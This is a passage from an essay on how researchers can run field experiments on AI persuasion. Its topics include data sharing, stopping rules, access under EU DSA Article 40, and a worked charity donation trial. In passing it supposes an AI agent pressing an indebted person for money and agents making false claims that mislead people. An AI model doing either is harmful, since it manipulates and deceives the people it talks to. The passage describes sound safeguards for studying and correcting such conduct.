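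Without the transcripts, other researchers can't check whether the fact-checking software judged a claim correctly, or look for forms of manipulation that the original team didn't think of. ICPSR, a social science data archive, holds data from the Meta studies securely and vets each application for access. A similar archive for persuasive conversations could reduce the problem by letting approved researchers analyse them without taking copies away.

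Limits on sharing study data also do little good if the deployer can train on it. A company that runs a fundraising agent has both the conversations and a record of who donated, and Meta has already used past clicks to train a model that writes better advertisements. The agreement should therefore forbid the deployer and its suppliers from training on conversations from the study. This may be the hardest term to negotiate, because the data could be worth more to them than the study's result.

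### Harm during the study

The Meta researchers preregistered a stopping rule, under which they would have ended a treatment early if it changed measures of people's welfare much more than expected, but this never happened.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a treatment is harmless and researchers test for harm five times at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 14% chance that at least one test will look significant. Using a threshold of about 1.6% for each test brings the overall chance back to 5%. Researchers should act on some events without waiting for a statistical test, such as an agent pressing for money after someone says they are in debt.

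An AI study also needs a plan for handling false claims made by the agent. People are poor at spotting these errors, so waiting for complaints won't work. Fact-checking software like that used by Hackenburg and colleagues could check the agent's messages every day. Only the deployer can contact the people who were misled, so the agreement has to require the deployer to send them corrections.

Correcting a false claim before the final survey may weaken the effect researchers want to measure. If the deployer would send corrections in normal use, they are part of the treatment and cause no bias. Otherwise, researchers can delay minor corrections until after the survey, but a wrong voting date or a dangerous medical claim needs correcting at once.

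### Access without an invitation

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data without relying on a company's voluntary cooperation. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, describes two kinds of access in its guide *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then sends the company a formal request on their behalf.

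ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to fall under these rules. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land (2026).

The right to public data won't help much with studying chatbots, because most conversations are private. The route for vetted researchers is more promising but slow. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mainly for social media data, and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission and the regulators had called the roundtable to prepare for the first requests to companies, so it seems no researcher had yet received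 data this way.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the early rejections in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the online portal opened, waited nearly four months and failed on five of seven criteria. The Irish regulator, which made the decision, didn't accept their proof that they were researchers because the documents weren't in one of its official languages. They now advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data security staff from the start.

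Article 40 also has limits that even a perfect application wouldn't overcome. It covers risks in the EU, so it won't help a study of American voters. It doesn't apply to small deployers, such as a firm that texts voters for a few dozen campaigns. Most importantly, it lets researchers request data but not require a company to run an experiment. They could ask OpenAI for the results of experiments it has already run on its users, but they couldn't make it withhold a feature from a random half of them.

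Users can give researchers access themselves by installing a tool, such as the browser extension in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT. A similar extension could switch off ChatGPT's memory for two months for a random half of the people who install it, and researchers could survey both groups' opinions before and after. OpenAI wouldn't have to agree, and the users would know what they had installed.

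Such a tool can randomize only what users can control. It can't hold the model fixed, reveal a hidden system prompt or record chats in a phone app, and a redesign of the website may break it. People who let researchers watch their conversations are probably unusual, and they may ask ChatGPT different questions while they are being watched.

Outside evaluators could see more if they worked inside a company. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to embed them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, so it isn't clear that the evaluators will study persuasion. If they do, they could check that a log of model versions is complete or that an experiment was randomized. But they would still depend on the company's permission, as the academics at Meta did. If they only test models before release, they will also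 miss the effects on users.

### A study of a charity's AI messages

A charity is one of the easier partners for a first field experiment because it keeps its own donation records and no election is at stake. Suppose a charity texts its past donors and is considering having an AI agent answer those who reply. It wants to know whether the agent would raise more money than its usual reply, a thank-you note with a link to the donation page. The researchers, however, want to know how much the agent's arguments change what people do.

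The charity first asks its supporters whether it may include them in research over the next year on its messages, some of which are written by AI. Suppose 120,000 agree. The researchers randomly assign all 120,000 in advance, although most will never reply.

| Group | People assigned | Expected replies at 5% | What people who reply get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive agent | 32,000 | 1,600 | A conversation about what a donation would achieve |
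| Neutral agent | 32,000 | 1,600 | Help with updating their address and contact details |
| Usual reply | 32,000 | 1,600 | The thank-you note and link |
| No text | 24,000 | None | Nothing, because the charity doesn't text them during the study |

The first three groups get the same opening text, and both agents say they are AI. The neutral agent is the placebo, and comparison with the usual reply shows what the charity would gain by switching.

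The main outcome is whether someone gives anything in the next six months, which is long enough to notice if people are only giving earlier than they otherwise would have. If 10% of people who reply would normally give, 1,600 people per group is enough to detect a rise to 13%. The researchers also compare total donations, and cap very large gifts so that a single donor can't decide the result.

The group that gets no text is included to detect whether the texts annoy people into not giving. Comparing this group with everyone who was texted, including those who never replied, would reveal a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in the share of people who give.

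The researchers preregister all of this and then check the group sizes as replies come in. With 4,800 replies, each group should have between about 1,536 and 1,664 people 95% of the time if random assignment is working. If only 1,450 people had reached the neutral agent, the software would probably be losing some of the people assigned to it.

The charity agrees to use one version of the model throughout and to log any change it can't avoid. The agent may use only facts from a sheet the researchers have checked, and software compares its messages with the sheet every night. Anyone who got a false claim receives a correction the next day and, if they have donated, the offer of a refund. The charity would keep sending corrections and offering refunds after the study, so the corrections are part of what it is testing. An outside statistician makes five checks of complaints and requests to leave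 the text list, using the stricter threshold, and can stop the study.

A research foundation pays the researchers. The charity gets 30 days to point out errors or personal details in the draft, but it can't block publication. The researchers must publish within a year of the last measurement. Approved researchers can study the transcripts in a secure archive, and neither the charity nor its AI supplier may train a model on them.

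The charity may worry most about the donations it gives up by having an agent talk to 1,600 people about their contact details. If the persuasive agent would have raised giving by 3 percentage points, the charity would lose 48 donors, or £1,440 at an average gift of £30. The trial's margin of error would be about 2 points either way, so a finding of no effect would rule out a 3-point gain, and the charity could decide not to buy the agent.
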